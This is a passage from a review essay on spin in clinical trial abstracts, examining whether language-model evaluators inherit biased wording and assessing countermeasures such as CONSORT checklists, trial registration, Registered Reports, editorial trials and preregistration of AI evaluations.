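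GPT-4o's results on the EMBER benchmark suggest that, when giving ratings, it penalizes doubt more than it rewards enthusiasm. An evaluator with this pattern would not raise its rating much for "excellent results", but it might mark down an abstract that honestly reports uncertainty.

A model could easily learn to **claim equivalence from a nonsignificant result**, because Hemming and colleagues found that this mistake is common in leading journals, even in text without spin. A ChatGPT-3.5 summary printed by Peters and Chin-Yee makes a similar mistake. The original abstract stated that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat in the trial's participants. The summary stated that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which turns one trial's nonsignificant result into a general rule.

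A single summary cannot show how often AI evaluators mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence that two treatments are equal. Current models identify failed trials well, but an evaluator must also recognise that the treatments may still differ when a trial misses its primary outcome. Researchers could test this with pairs of trials that have the same nonsignificant estimate, one with a narrow confidence interval and one with a wide interval. A sound evaluator would be much more willing to call the treatments equal in the trial with the narrow interval.

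**Causal wording.** In one example from the same collection, an abstract reported that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also turns an association into a cause. In another example, about weight-loss surgery and cancer, DeepSeek kept the words "associated with".

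Their coding did not count causal claims separately, so how often they occur is unknown. They have published all the summaries, so anyone could recode those of observational studies to find out. Until someone does, the main reason to expect this habit is how often authors use causal wording.

Older models did not tend to add unsupported recommendations, which Cochrane members considered the most misleading type of spin in abstracts. With the simple request, the four older models turned a description into a recommendation in 19 of 800 summaries and did the reverse in 30. By comparison, they introduced generic statements in 148 summaries and removed them in 62. Peters and Chin-Yee give no such breakdown for the newer models, but one summary by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did strengthen a recommendation, replacing "supporting the use of" a Mediterranean diet with "preferred dietary approach".

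When models **stress secondary or subgroup results**, they mostly seem to follow the abstract they are summarising. For example, the summary of the leukaemia trial that emphasised better results in girls was based on a spun abstract. When models summarised trial records instead, the single annotator found little selective reporting. A stronger test would give a model a full table of results, with a nonsignificant primary outcome and a significant secondary one, and ask it to write the abstract. A model that had learned this kind of spin would put the secondary result first more often when it was the only favourable one.

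**Omitted harms.** An evaluator that receives only the abstract cannot know which side effects it omits. But a model trained on thousands of abstracts that don't mention harms may treat the omission as normal. Researchers could test this with three versions of an abstract, one reporting few side effects, one reporting many and one not mentioning them. If a model rates the last version as highly as the first, it is treating missing information as if it meant few side effects.

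**Outcome switching.** An abstract with a switched outcome can look exactly like an honest one, so a model can learn the difference only if its training data also included the trial's registration or an article exposing the switch. Human reviewers miss most switches too, and an evaluator, however it was trained, needs the registration to do better.

### An experiment that could show inheritance

None of these studies changed the amount of spin in the training text while keeping everything else the same. To test whether models inherit spin, researchers could collect articles with spun abstracts and have experts remove one type of spin from each abstract, such as unjustified claims of equivalence, without changing the results or length. They could then train identical copies of a pretrained model, some on the original abstracts and some on the rewritten ones.

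Each copy would then receive the results of new trials, without the authors' conclusions, and write its own conclusions. Coders who did not know how each copy had been trained would count the unjustified claims of equivalence. If the copies trained on the original abstracts made more of these claims, the training text would be the cause. If those copies also overgeneralised more, they would have learned a generally bolder style as well as one particular error.

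Such an experiment is manageable in size. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues found differences between models after training on just 1,000 abstracts. About 290 test conclusions from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unjustified claims from 20% to 30%. The researchers would also need several copies in each group, because two training runs on the same text can produce slightly different models. The copies could then rate spun and neutral abstracts to show whether a habit learned in writing also affects evaluation. Giving half the copies the same preference training would show whether that training strengthens or removes the habit.

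This experiment would prove that inheritance can happen, but not that it explains the behaviour of any commercial model, whose training text is usually secret. For existing models, *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes comparing the true success rate of trials in each field of medicine, taken from registries, with the success rate of trials published in journals. If models overestimated success most in the fields with the largest gap, selective publication would be a likely cause. But fields differ in many other ways, so the training experiment would give stronger evidence.

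## Trials of medicine's countermeasures against spin

Ordinary peer review leaves a lot of spin in abstracts, so medical journals have tried more specific remedies. Most studies of these remedies measured completeness, the number of checklist items a report covers. But a complete abstract can still have spin. The breast cancer abstract reported its primary outcome in full and still concluded that the new drug was "at least as effective". More complete reporting helps careful readers check a conclusion, but may not improve the conclusion itself.

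### A checklist for abstracts

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what a trial report should contain. It dates from 1996, and a version for abstracts followed in 2008. Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues (2008), in *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, describe how they surveyed editors, researchers and health professionals about 27 possible items and then settled the list after a meeting. For journal abstracts it has 16 items: the title, trial design, participants, interventions, objective, primary outcome, randomisation, blinding, numbers randomised, recruitment status, numbers analysed, primary result, harms, conclusions, registration and funding. These six have the most to do with spin:

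| Item | What the abstract should state | Spin it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | The planned main outcome and when investigators measured it | Passing off a secondary outcome as the main one |
| Numbers analysed | How many patients in each group the analysis included | Quietly leaving out patients |
| Primary result | The result in each group, the size of the effect and its confidence interval | Omitting a failed outcome, or claiming equality from a wide interval |
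| Harms | Important side effects, or the fact that there were none | Omitting harms |
| Conclusions | An interpretation that fits the results and weighs benefits against harms | Unsupported claims and overgeneralisation |
| Registration | The registry's name and the trial's number | Outcome switching |

The developers found that 250 to 300 words were enough to cover all the items, so lack of space is rarely a good reason to omit the primary result from an abstract.

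*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) updated the list. An abstract should now state whether the trial aimed to show superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority, and should give important harms for each group. Stating the aim makes an unsupported claim of equivalence easier to spot. The guidance also warns against spin by name and tells authors not to report only the significant secondary outcomes or subgroups.

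Most items require a fact, and an editor can quickly see whether it is there. The conclusions item is harder to enforce because someone has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the results.

### What enforcement changed

*Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* (Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues, 2012) scored 955 trial abstracts that five leading medical journals published from 2006 to 2009. Two of the journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The Lancet*, enforced the 2008 CONSORT checklist. They emailed authors to ask for a revised abstract, or their assistant editors made the changes. The *BMJ* mentioned the checklist in its instructions to authors but did not enforce it, and *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* did not mention it.

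The team counted how many of nine items each abstract reported. Fewer than half of the abstracts had reported each of these items in 2006, and they included the primary result and harms. The team used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a change and tests whether later months depart from it. At the two enforcing journals, the mean number of items per abstract had already risen from 1.52 in January 2006 to 2.56 just before the checklist appeared. It then jumped by 1.50 (p = 0.0037). By December 2009 it was 5.41, compared with about 3.5 if the earlier trend had continued. There was no significant change at the other three journals.

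The journals chose their own policies, so other changes at *Annals* and *The Lancet* may have contributed. The two people who scored the abstracts also knew which journal each one came from, and one had helped write the checklist. But scores jumped suddenly only at the two journals that enforced the checklist, which is fairly good evidence that enforcement works.

This is evidence about completeness, though. The team did not measure spin, and some of the nine items, such as how investigators concealed the order of treatment assignments, have little to do with it.

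### Spin in structured abstracts

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*, measured both completeness and spin. Two readers scored 182 abstracts on the 16 items, and the mean score was 4.57. Only 10 abstracts clearly named the primary outcome, and only 4 gave its result in full. The readers also checked the 51 abstracts of trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes for spin and found it in 40. So few abstracts were complete that these figures can't show whether completeness prevents spin.

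An abstract can meet the checklist's item on conclusions and still contain spin. The two readers judged that 154 of the 182 abstracts met this item and 28 did not, yet they found spin in 39 conclusions. At least 11 conclusions must therefore have met the item despite containing spin.

Good reporting of the results does not guarantee a sound conclusion either. In the cardiology audit by Khan and colleagues, 16 of the 53 abstracts with spin had it only in their conclusions. Well-reported results may still protect readers from such a conclusion, as they perhaps did for the Japanese physicians.

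### Registration and outcome switching

Registration commits authors to a primary outcome before the first patient enrols, whereas a checklist applies when they write up the trial. According to the CONSORT 2025 guidance, an international committee of medical editors announced in 2004 that its journals would consider only trials registered before enrolment began, and registrations rose substantially.

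These records have revealed frequent outcome switching. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of 27 studies, found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found at least one change in 130 of 389 trials (33%). In about half of these, the authors had omitted a registered primary outcome or no longer labelled it as primary.

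Registration provides little protection if it is late or vague. The researchers could not check another 170 trials because four had no registration, 92 had registered only after the study ended, and 74 had registered no clear primary outcome.

When investigators change an outcome, sometimes for good reasons, the change tends to favour significant results. Won, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, compared registrations with articles for 64 acupuncture trials and found discrepancies in 25. Fifteen of these favoured a significant result, six did not, and four could not be classified. In one insomnia trial, the investigators had registered a severity score and several measures of sleep as primary outcomes. The sleep measures were nonsignificant, and the article presented them as secondary.

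Requiring registration may reduce switching of primary outcomes. In *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture*, the published primary outcome was inconsistent with the registered one in 13 of 38 trials (34%) in journals that required registration and 19 of 33 (58%) in other journals (p = 0.048). The two groups of journals probably differ in other ways too.

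### Does registration reduce spin?

Won and colleagues also looked for spin in the abstract conclusions of 78 acupuncture trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes. They counted a trial as prospectively registered if investigators registered it no later than a month after the first patient enrolled.

| Registration | Trials | Any spin | Conclusion mentions only effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
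| Prospective | 27 | 13 (48%) | 7 (26%) |
| Retrospective | 25 | 14 (56%) | 11 (44%) |
| None | 26 | 17 (65%) | 17 (65%) |

Won and colleagues found no significant difference in spin between registered trials of both kinds and unregistered ones (p = 0.335), and they conclude that spin "was not associated with trial registration status". But they had too few trials to support that conclusion. Prospectively registered trials had spin 17 percentage points less often than unregistered ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44 points less often to 9 points more often, so registration could have a large benefit or none.

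The difference is clearer in the last column. All 17 spun conclusions from unregistered trials presented the treatment as effective without acknowledging that the primary outcome was nonsignificant. Six of the 13 from prospectively registered trials acknowledged it but still emphasised a benefit. Registration may therefore make spin milder. However, Won and colleagues did not plan this comparison, and it is one of several the data allow, so it deserves the same caution as a striking subgroup result.

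The comparison may also understate the benefit of registration, because auditors can't look for this kind of spin unless a trial names a primary outcome. Only 59 of the 187 unregistered trials named one, compared with 110 of the 135 registered trials, so the audit left out the vaguest unregistered reports. But registered trials also tended to be larger and to have better safeguards in their random assignment. Careful investigators may be more likely both to register their trials and to write sound conclusions, in which case registration would not be the cause of the difference in spin.

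Registering a trial doesn't eliminate spin. Hamdan and colleagues audited only registered trials in allergy and immunology, and 53% of the abstracts had spin.

### Registered Reports

In a Registered Report, the journal accepts or rejects a study before the researchers collect any data. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that reviewers first assess the question and the planned methods. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval, but authors may add exploratory analyses. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

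The promise removes one motive for spin, since authors no longer need an impressive result to get their paper accepted. It also stops journals from rejecting a study because it found no effect.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers in psychology. As mentioned earlier, 44% of the Registered Reports had positive results, compared with 96% of the ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues suggest that the Registered Report format plausibly reduced publication bias, false positives or both.

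But researchers chose which format to use. They may prefer a Registered Report for testing an idea they doubt or repeating an experiment whose result looks suspicious, and either habit would lower the share of positive results among Registered Reports. If anything, therefore, the gap of 52 percentage points overstates the format's effect.

*Preregistration in practice* cites two other comparisons, which found smaller gaps. They covered all kinds of preregistered psychology studies, including some Registered Reports. In one, 64% of preregistered studies and 79% of other studies had positive results. In the other, the figures were 48% and 66%. These gaps may be smaller than the 52-point gap partly because ordinary preregistration doesn't guarantee publication.

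Research on the paranormal provides an unusual check, because most scientists are confident that the effects do not exist. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports* analyzed experiments on extrasensory perception and moving objects with the mind. It found that 8.4% of tests in Registered Reports were significant (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%), compared with 28.4% in other papers (21.5% to 36.4%). Only the rate in Registered Reports is consistent with chance. A difference in how plausible the ideas were is unlikely to explain this gap, because both groups of papers tested the same kind of doubtful idea.

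*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity, which is some evidence against the worry that the format might favour safe, dull research.

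None of these studies counted spin. Researchers still write the abstract of a Registered Report after they know the results, and they more often have a null result to describe, which is when spin is most common. The promise of publication may make them more candid, but a rise in null results isn't evidence that it does.

### Six trials of editorial interventions

Journals can also intervene while a manuscript is under review. In a trial at *BMJ Open*, Ghannad, Yang and colleagues (2021) randomised 184 manuscripts and gave half the authors short instructions on avoiding spin in the abstract's conclusion. They could analyse the 108 manuscripts that came back revised. Of the six trials below, this is the only one that measured spin.

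The other trials measured completeness of reporting or agreement with the registration. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and Altman, 2016) tested a website that generated a checklist suited to each author's trial. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of the Most Important Reporting Guideline Items* (Speich, Mann and colleagues) reports two trials in which reviewers received an email listing ten important and often neglected items. One trial used CONSORT for reports of results, and the other used SPIRIT, the equivalent checklist for trial protocols.

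Jones, Adams and colleagues had 13 journals tell reviewers which primary outcomes the investigators had registered (*Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*). Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) had a CONSORT specialist check manuscripts at *BMJ Open* and write specific requests to the authors (*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*).

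| Intervention | Reports analysed | Measure | With | Without | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to authors | 108 | Conclusions with spin | 57% | 63% | −6 points (−24 to 13) |
| Web tool for authors | 197 | Relevant CONSORT items reported | 51% | 47% | 4 points (−2 to 10) |
| Reminder to reviewers, results | 243 | Ten CONSORT items reported | 67.4% | 65.9% | 1.5 points (−3.8 to 6.9) |
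| Reminder to reviewers, protocols | 178 | Ten SPIRIT items reported | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Registered outcomes sent to reviewers | 173 | Primary outcome matches registration | 40% | 38% | −6 points (90% interval −27 to 15) |
| Check by a specialist | 24 | Items reported, out of eight | 7.01 | 5.68 | 1.43 items (0.31 to 2.58) |

The differences in the last two rows come from statistical models, so they don't equal the simple gap between the groups.

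### Instructions about spin

*An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature*, a notice in the drug bulletin DTB about the trial by Ghannad and colleagues, is more definite than the data support. The confidence interval includes both an increase in spin and a fall from 63% to about 39% of conclusions, which would be a considerable success for a short message. The trial makes it very unlikely that the message eliminates nearly all spin, but it can't distinguish a useful effect from none.

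To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in spin from 63% to 53%, a trial would need about 380 revised manuscripts in each group, seven times as many as Ghannad and colleagues had. Even a fall of this size would be worthwhile, since the instructions cost almost nothing to send.

### Where the reminders lost their effect

The two reminder trials are more informative. Speich and colleagues decided in advance that the reminder would be worthwhile if it led authors to report one more item in ten. Both trials' confidence intervals end below seven percentage points, so they exclude a benefit that large. Reminding reviewers of a checklist does little to make published articles more complete, and it seems unlikely to have a large effect on spin, which the emails were not about.

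Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, read the reviews of 533 manuscripts from these trials to find out why. The reminder did prompt reviewers to ask for clarification. At least one reviewer did so for 21.1% of the ten items when reviewers received the email, compared with 13.1% when they did not. This gap of 8.0 percentage points fell to 4.2 when Ramirez and colleagues counted only published manuscripts, and to 2.6 when they counted only items that the published article then reported adequately. They attribute the drop to rejected manuscripts and to authors who did not make the requested changes.

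The first of these losses arises because they counted only the requests made in published manuscripts but divided by the items in all manuscripts, including rejected ones. Among published manuscripts alone, reviewers queried 20.5% of items with the reminder and 13.0% without it, a gap of 7.6 points. Rejection therefore removed almost none of the effect.

The second loss is real, because the published articles adequately reported only about 55% of the items reviewers had queried. With the same correction, the gap in items both queried and adequately reported is 4.6 points. Some authors would have fixed these items without a request, so the true benefit is probably smaller. A gain of two or three points would fit both this analysis and the original trials, but would be only about a quarter of an item per article.

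Training reviewers doesn't seem to work any better. Ramirez and colleagues cite a 2023 Cochrane review of ten randomised trials, which found that training led to little or no improvement in the quality of their peer reviews.

### Telling reviewers what investigators registered

Reviewers rarely notice outcome switching, so giving them the registered outcome seems a promising remedy. Jones and colleagues tested this in a stepped-wedge trial, in which all 13 journals began with their usual practice and switched to the intervention in random order. This design lets researchers compare each journal with itself while allowing for changes over time, but it left only 68 published trials from the intervention period.

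The result is too imprecise to show that the idea fails, because the interval runs from 27 percentage points less agreement with the registration to 15 points more.

The measure also limited how much the intervention could improve the result. According to the trial's registration, *The effect of providing peer reviewers with registry information on consistency* (2018), a trial without a prospectively registered primary outcome counted as inconsistent. Reviewers can't add a prospective registration after the fact, so for such trials the email could improve the result only if it led the journal to reject the manuscript. Restricting the measure to trials with a clear, early registration would have tested more directly whether reviewers can get authors to restore a switched outcome.

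### Giving the job to a specialist

Of the six interventions, only the check by a specialist had a clear benefit. The specialist, a doctoral student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years, compared each manuscript with eight CONSORT items and listed what was missing, with an example of good reporting for each point. The editor sent this list to the authors with the reviewers' comments. Some of the largest improvements were in how authors defined their outcomes and whether they gave results with a measure of precision, both of which help readers detect spin.

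The trial had only 24 manuscripts from one journal, and the interval runs from a third of an item to more than two and a half items. The result also depends on how Blanco and colleagues scored manuscripts that journal editors rejected, which had no revised version. They gave each of these 8 − *b* points, where *b* was its original score, so a rejected manuscript that had reported three items received five points and one that had reported seven received one. This scoring gives a journal credit for rejecting poorly reported trials, but part of the score may therefore reflect rejections instead of better writing.

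Even so, the finding is consistent with what happened at *Annals* and *The Lancet*, where the journals themselves also asked authors for specific changes. The reminder emails relied on busy reviewers to pass the message on, and the reviewers did so for only a minority of items.

Each check took the specialist an average of 87 minutes. A journal handling 500 trials a year would need about 725 hours of checking, less than half of a full-time job. Checking the conclusion against the primary result and the registration would take additional time, and no specialist in the six trials had that task. PCORI's reviewers look for spin, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much they remove.

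## Which countermeasures carry over to AI evaluators

A checklist makes a missing result easier to notice, registration sets the primary outcome in advance, and a reminder directs a reviewer's attention. Each relies on how people or journals work, and a language model may work differently. A countermeasure's success or failure in medicine therefore may not carry over to an AI evaluator.

### Filling in a form before reading the conclusion

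Structured reporting requires authors to state certain facts. An AI evaluator cannot require this, but it can collect the same facts before it considers the authors' interpretation. Intermediate steps do change ratings. When models had to judge whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the effect of spin fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. But judging that an abstract contains spin may only make a model harsher, whereas filling in a form with the facts would give it evidence to rate.

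This takes three separate requests to the model. In the first, the model receives the abstract without its conclusion and fills in a form with the planned primary outcome, the estimate, the confidence interval and the harms. In the second, it receives only the completed form and gives a rating. In the third, it receives the form and the abstract's conclusion and judges whether they agree. The words "at least as effective" cannot raise the rating because the model doesn't receive them until the third request. If one request covered everything, the conclusion would be in the model's input while it filled in the form.

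Authors also interpret their findings in the results section, so removing the conclusion is not enough. In the spun abstract of the breast cancer trial, the results section states that treatment A "was as effective as" comparator B. The form should therefore accept only numbers and the names of outcomes. The table shows what a careful evaluator would enter from the two versions of the abstract that Yun and colleagues print.

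| Item | Spun version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Aim (superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Primary outcome | Time to progression | Time to progression |
| Estimate | Hazard ratio 0.92 | Hazard ratio 0.92 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.74 to 1.14 | 0.74 to 1.14 |
| Non-inferiority margin | Not reported | Not reported |
| Results for outcomes missing from the abstract's own list | Clinical benefit | Deaths |
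| Harms | No figures | Deaths 35.4% on A, 33.5% on B; no figures for side effects |

The primary outcome, estimate and interval are the same in both columns, so spin would not affect a rating based only on those rows.

An evaluator can also judge the result from these figures without relying on the authors' wording. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate is ln 0.92 = −0.083 and its standard error is (ln 1.14 − ln 0.74)/3.92 = 0.110, so the estimate favours treatment A by 0.76 standard errors. If every true effect had been equally plausible before the trial, there would be about a 78% chance that treatment A slows progression more than comparator B, and about a 10% chance that it cuts the rate by a fifth or more. Few new drugs beat established ones by much, so a sensible evaluator would lower both probabilities.

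The last request is to check the authors' claim against the interval. "At least as effective" would require an interval entirely at or below 1, or below a margin set in advance, and this one extends to 1.14. The neutral version's "not more effective", taken literally, also fails, because the interval extends down to 0.74. The check catches both spin and the opposite error, which a search for spin alone would miss.

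No model can complete the form from the abstract alone. Neither version mentions that the investigators designed the trial to show superiority. The spun version also omits time to treatment failure from its list of outcomes, so an evaluator has no reason to notice that the result is missing.

### How reliably models fill in such a form

Laï-king and Paroubek (2025), in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, turned the CONSORT items for abstracts into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the abstract gives the primary result for each group, the effect size and its precision. They compared models' answers with experts' for 4,272 abstract-question pairs. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, was right 85% of the time when the prompt included five worked examples and asked for an explanation before the answer.

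The model's 85% accuracy is less impressive because it did best on items where nearly all the abstracts had the same answer. For one of the two sets of trials, always answering no would have been right on 70% of the questions. If a model is right 85% of the time on each item of a six-item form, and its errors are independent, it completes the whole form correctly only 38% of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are probably better.

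Missing information is the hardest thing for models to detect. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models on the 2010 checklist without worked examples and concluded that the models could not reliably detect omissions. Their main systematic error was to classify unreported items as "not applicable", especially items about changes to a trial's methods or outcomes.

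Some of these errors may be unavoidable. The item does not apply if investigators never changed their outcomes, but it applies and went unreported if they changed them without saying so. The article can look the same in both cases, so an evaluator can determine the right answer only from the registration or protocol.

Models do much better on the most important entry, whether the trial met its primary outcome. In one test, three recent models were right for 96% or 97% of cancer trials, but their input was the whole abstract. In the earlier test by Koechli, Windisch and colleagues, every version of the input also included the conclusion. Neither test measured how well models extract the result with the conclusion removed, which is what the form requires.

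Requiring an exact quotation for every entry would be an easy safeguard, because a simple program can check that the quoted words occur in the abstract. Any item without a valid quotation would count as not reported. This would stop a model from inventing figures or excusing a gap as "not applicable", but not from quoting a real number for the wrong outcome.

### Matching planned and reported outcomes

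Registration exposes a switched outcome only if someone compares the record with the article. Human reviewers mostly don't, so automating this comparison could improve review more than automating the parts that people already do well.

DeSpin, a prototype from 2020, was an early attempt. It divided the work into smaller tasks, such as extracting the primary and reported outcomes from an article and judging whether two outcomes were the same. Its developers trained small language models for these tasks on hand-labelled examples.

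Ajdovec and colleagues tested whether general models could make the comparison without that training. They used pairs of outcomes that another team had extracted from trial articles and labelled. In one pair, the article named log HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, as the primary outcome and reported "glycaemic control", which the annotator counted as a match. In another, the outcome was blood pressure and the article reported only systolic pressure, which the annotator did not count as a match. The annotator's first decision was lenient, since "glycaemic control" could also refer to a different measurement.

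Three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, voted on whether 2,496 pairs matched. Their precision (the share of claimed matches that were real) was 0.76 and their recall (the share of real matches found) was 0.79, which gives an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, of 0.78. They classified about 90% of the pairs correctly, but always answering "different" would have been correct for about 79%. Older models trained specifically for the task had F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.90, on a version of the data that still contained duplicates.

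These figures imply that the models rejected about 110 of 534 true matches and accepted about 135 of 1,962 false ones. An honest report with one primary outcome would therefore have about a 21% chance of being wrongly flagged.

The 7% rate of false matches adds up over a whole article, because a program checking for a dropped primary outcome has to compare it with every outcome the article reports. If the article reports ten other outcomes and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%, so the program would miss the omission about half the time. Stronger models will probably make fewer errors, but developers should test them on whole articles as well as on single pairs.

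All the pairs also came from the articles themselves. If authors rewrote the methods section to name the new outcome as primary, even a perfect matcher would find no mismatch. CONSORT asks authors to include the registration number in the abstract, so an evaluator with web access could look up the original record. That helps only if the trial was registered early and in specific terms.

Registered Reports have a simple equivalent for AI reviewers. A journal can give the model the paper without its results and record its score for the question and methods before supplying the rest. This would prevent what happened with the orthopaedic reviewers, who scored the methods higher when the result was positive. The methods section of an ordinary paper is written after the results are known, so it may still hint at them.

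### Reporting standards and registration for AI evaluations

AI evaluators also review papers about AI systems, and any claim that an evaluator resists spin itself comes from an AI evaluation. A reviewer can check these reports against a study plan only if one exists, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of the consequences, giving the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result.

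*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed reporting standard, and it covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It cites CONSORT as a precedent and lists 28 questions that a developer's report should answer. The report should identify the exact version of the model and describe how the testers prompted it. It should give average scores with their uncertainty, the number of runs and a comparison with human performance. If a model graded the answers, the report should state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other graders.

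STREAM's questions about interpretation are the most useful against spin. A developer should state which results would show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability. It should also state what evidence would overturn its conclusion and whether it registered this in advance. Developers can withhold sensitive details if an outside body has seen them and provides a statement for the report.

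Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and found that none gave concrete conditions for overturning its conclusions. The three reports together covered 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, but individual evaluations generally met far fewer. The reports came out before STREAM, so these results are a baseline, not a measure of compliance. Like CONSORT, STREAM concerns what a report contains, so a developer could answer every question and still overstate the result.

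Other proposals start before the evaluation. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a protocol with six phases, from setting goals to reviewing the conclusions. At the end of the third phase, before collecting data, evaluators submit their plan to a repository that records the date. Their final report must explain any departure from the plan. The plan can remain private, which suits companies but prevents most readers from checking it.

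*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that also requires researchers to specify in advance the primary outcome, the full text of the prompts, the rules for excluding answers and, where a model grades the results, that model's version and prompt. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse, so a researcher who reported only one combination could have supported either conclusion.

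Registration is weaker here than in medicine. Investigators register a drug trial before its results exist, but a researcher can run a released model many times in private and then register the version that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the plan along with a rule for choosing a future model, then running the plan on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models in two tasks that had no true effect. When a configuration produced a false result with one model, it did not produce one with the next model 73.9% of the time in one task and 72.7% in the other.

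The second figure is weak evidence. In that task the model compared 100 pairs of food diaries, and a configuration counted as producing a false result if the later day came out lower in calories at least 53% of the time instead of 50%. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Some of the false results may therefore have been due to chance, and such results often fail to recur. Thomas and colleagues also registered a test on a new model, where six of seven false results disappeared. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 42% to nearly 100%.

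*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used the form of registration most directly aimed at spin. Its registered plan set specific wording for the abstract for each possible range of results. Anyone can check the published abstract against the wording allowed for its result, and an AI evaluator could do so easily. According to the paper, the registration came before the preprint, but the commitment is most valuable if it also came before the results were known.

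*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 AI results on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. None of the benchmarks had a link to a registration. Some AI evaluations may still be registered, since the system gathers its data from existing catalogues that may not record such links. But a reader or evaluator starting from those catalogues would find no registered plan to check the results against.

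### Instructions at every call

An instruction in an evaluator's prompt may have a larger effect on a model than emailed reminders had on reviewers, which raised the share of items reported by less than two percentage points. A reviewer can forget the reminder or leave it out of the review, and the authors can ignore the request if the reviewer does make it. The prompt instruction is part of the model's input for every abstract, and it depends on the authors' cooperation only if the model writes a review rather than producing a rating.

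But models don't always apply an instruction well. After looking at the mistakes of one model, OLMo, Ajdovec and colleagues added an instruction to reject outcomes that authors had reported only in part. F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for OLMo and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Mistral. It fell slightly for BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral, and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Llama 3.

The instruction made Llama 3 too strict. The model accepted about 7 of the 1,962 false matches, down from about 63, but it also rejected 67% of the true matches, up from 42%. If used to detect switched outcomes, it would have caught nearly all of them but wrongly flagged most authors who hadn't switched. The instruction changed the model's strictness more than its ability to tell true matches from false ones.

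Instructions also fail if they are too general. A request to avoid inaccuracies made summaries overgeneralise more, while detailed instructions to match each claim to its evidence reduced overstatement in research reports. "Be sceptical of spin" does not specify which figure a model should look at or how far it should lower its rating. A person or program can check the response to a more specific instruction, such as "State the confidence interval, then state whether the conclusion holds at both ends of it."

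Instructions can't supply facts that an abstract omits, such as side effects. The prompt should therefore let the evaluator answer that the harms are unknown, because requiring a number would force it to guess.

### A test that crosses wording with results

An organisation that uses an AI evaluator needs to know whether any of these measures worked. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. That is not enough for spin, because spin raised the clinicians' own ratings by 0.71 points, and a model that reproduced their judgements perfectly would also give higher ratings when an abstract contained spin.

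Measuring the spin effect alone is not enough either, because a model that ignores the abstract would show no effect and pass. A better test would vary the result and the wording independently, as Jankowski and colleagues did for human readers.

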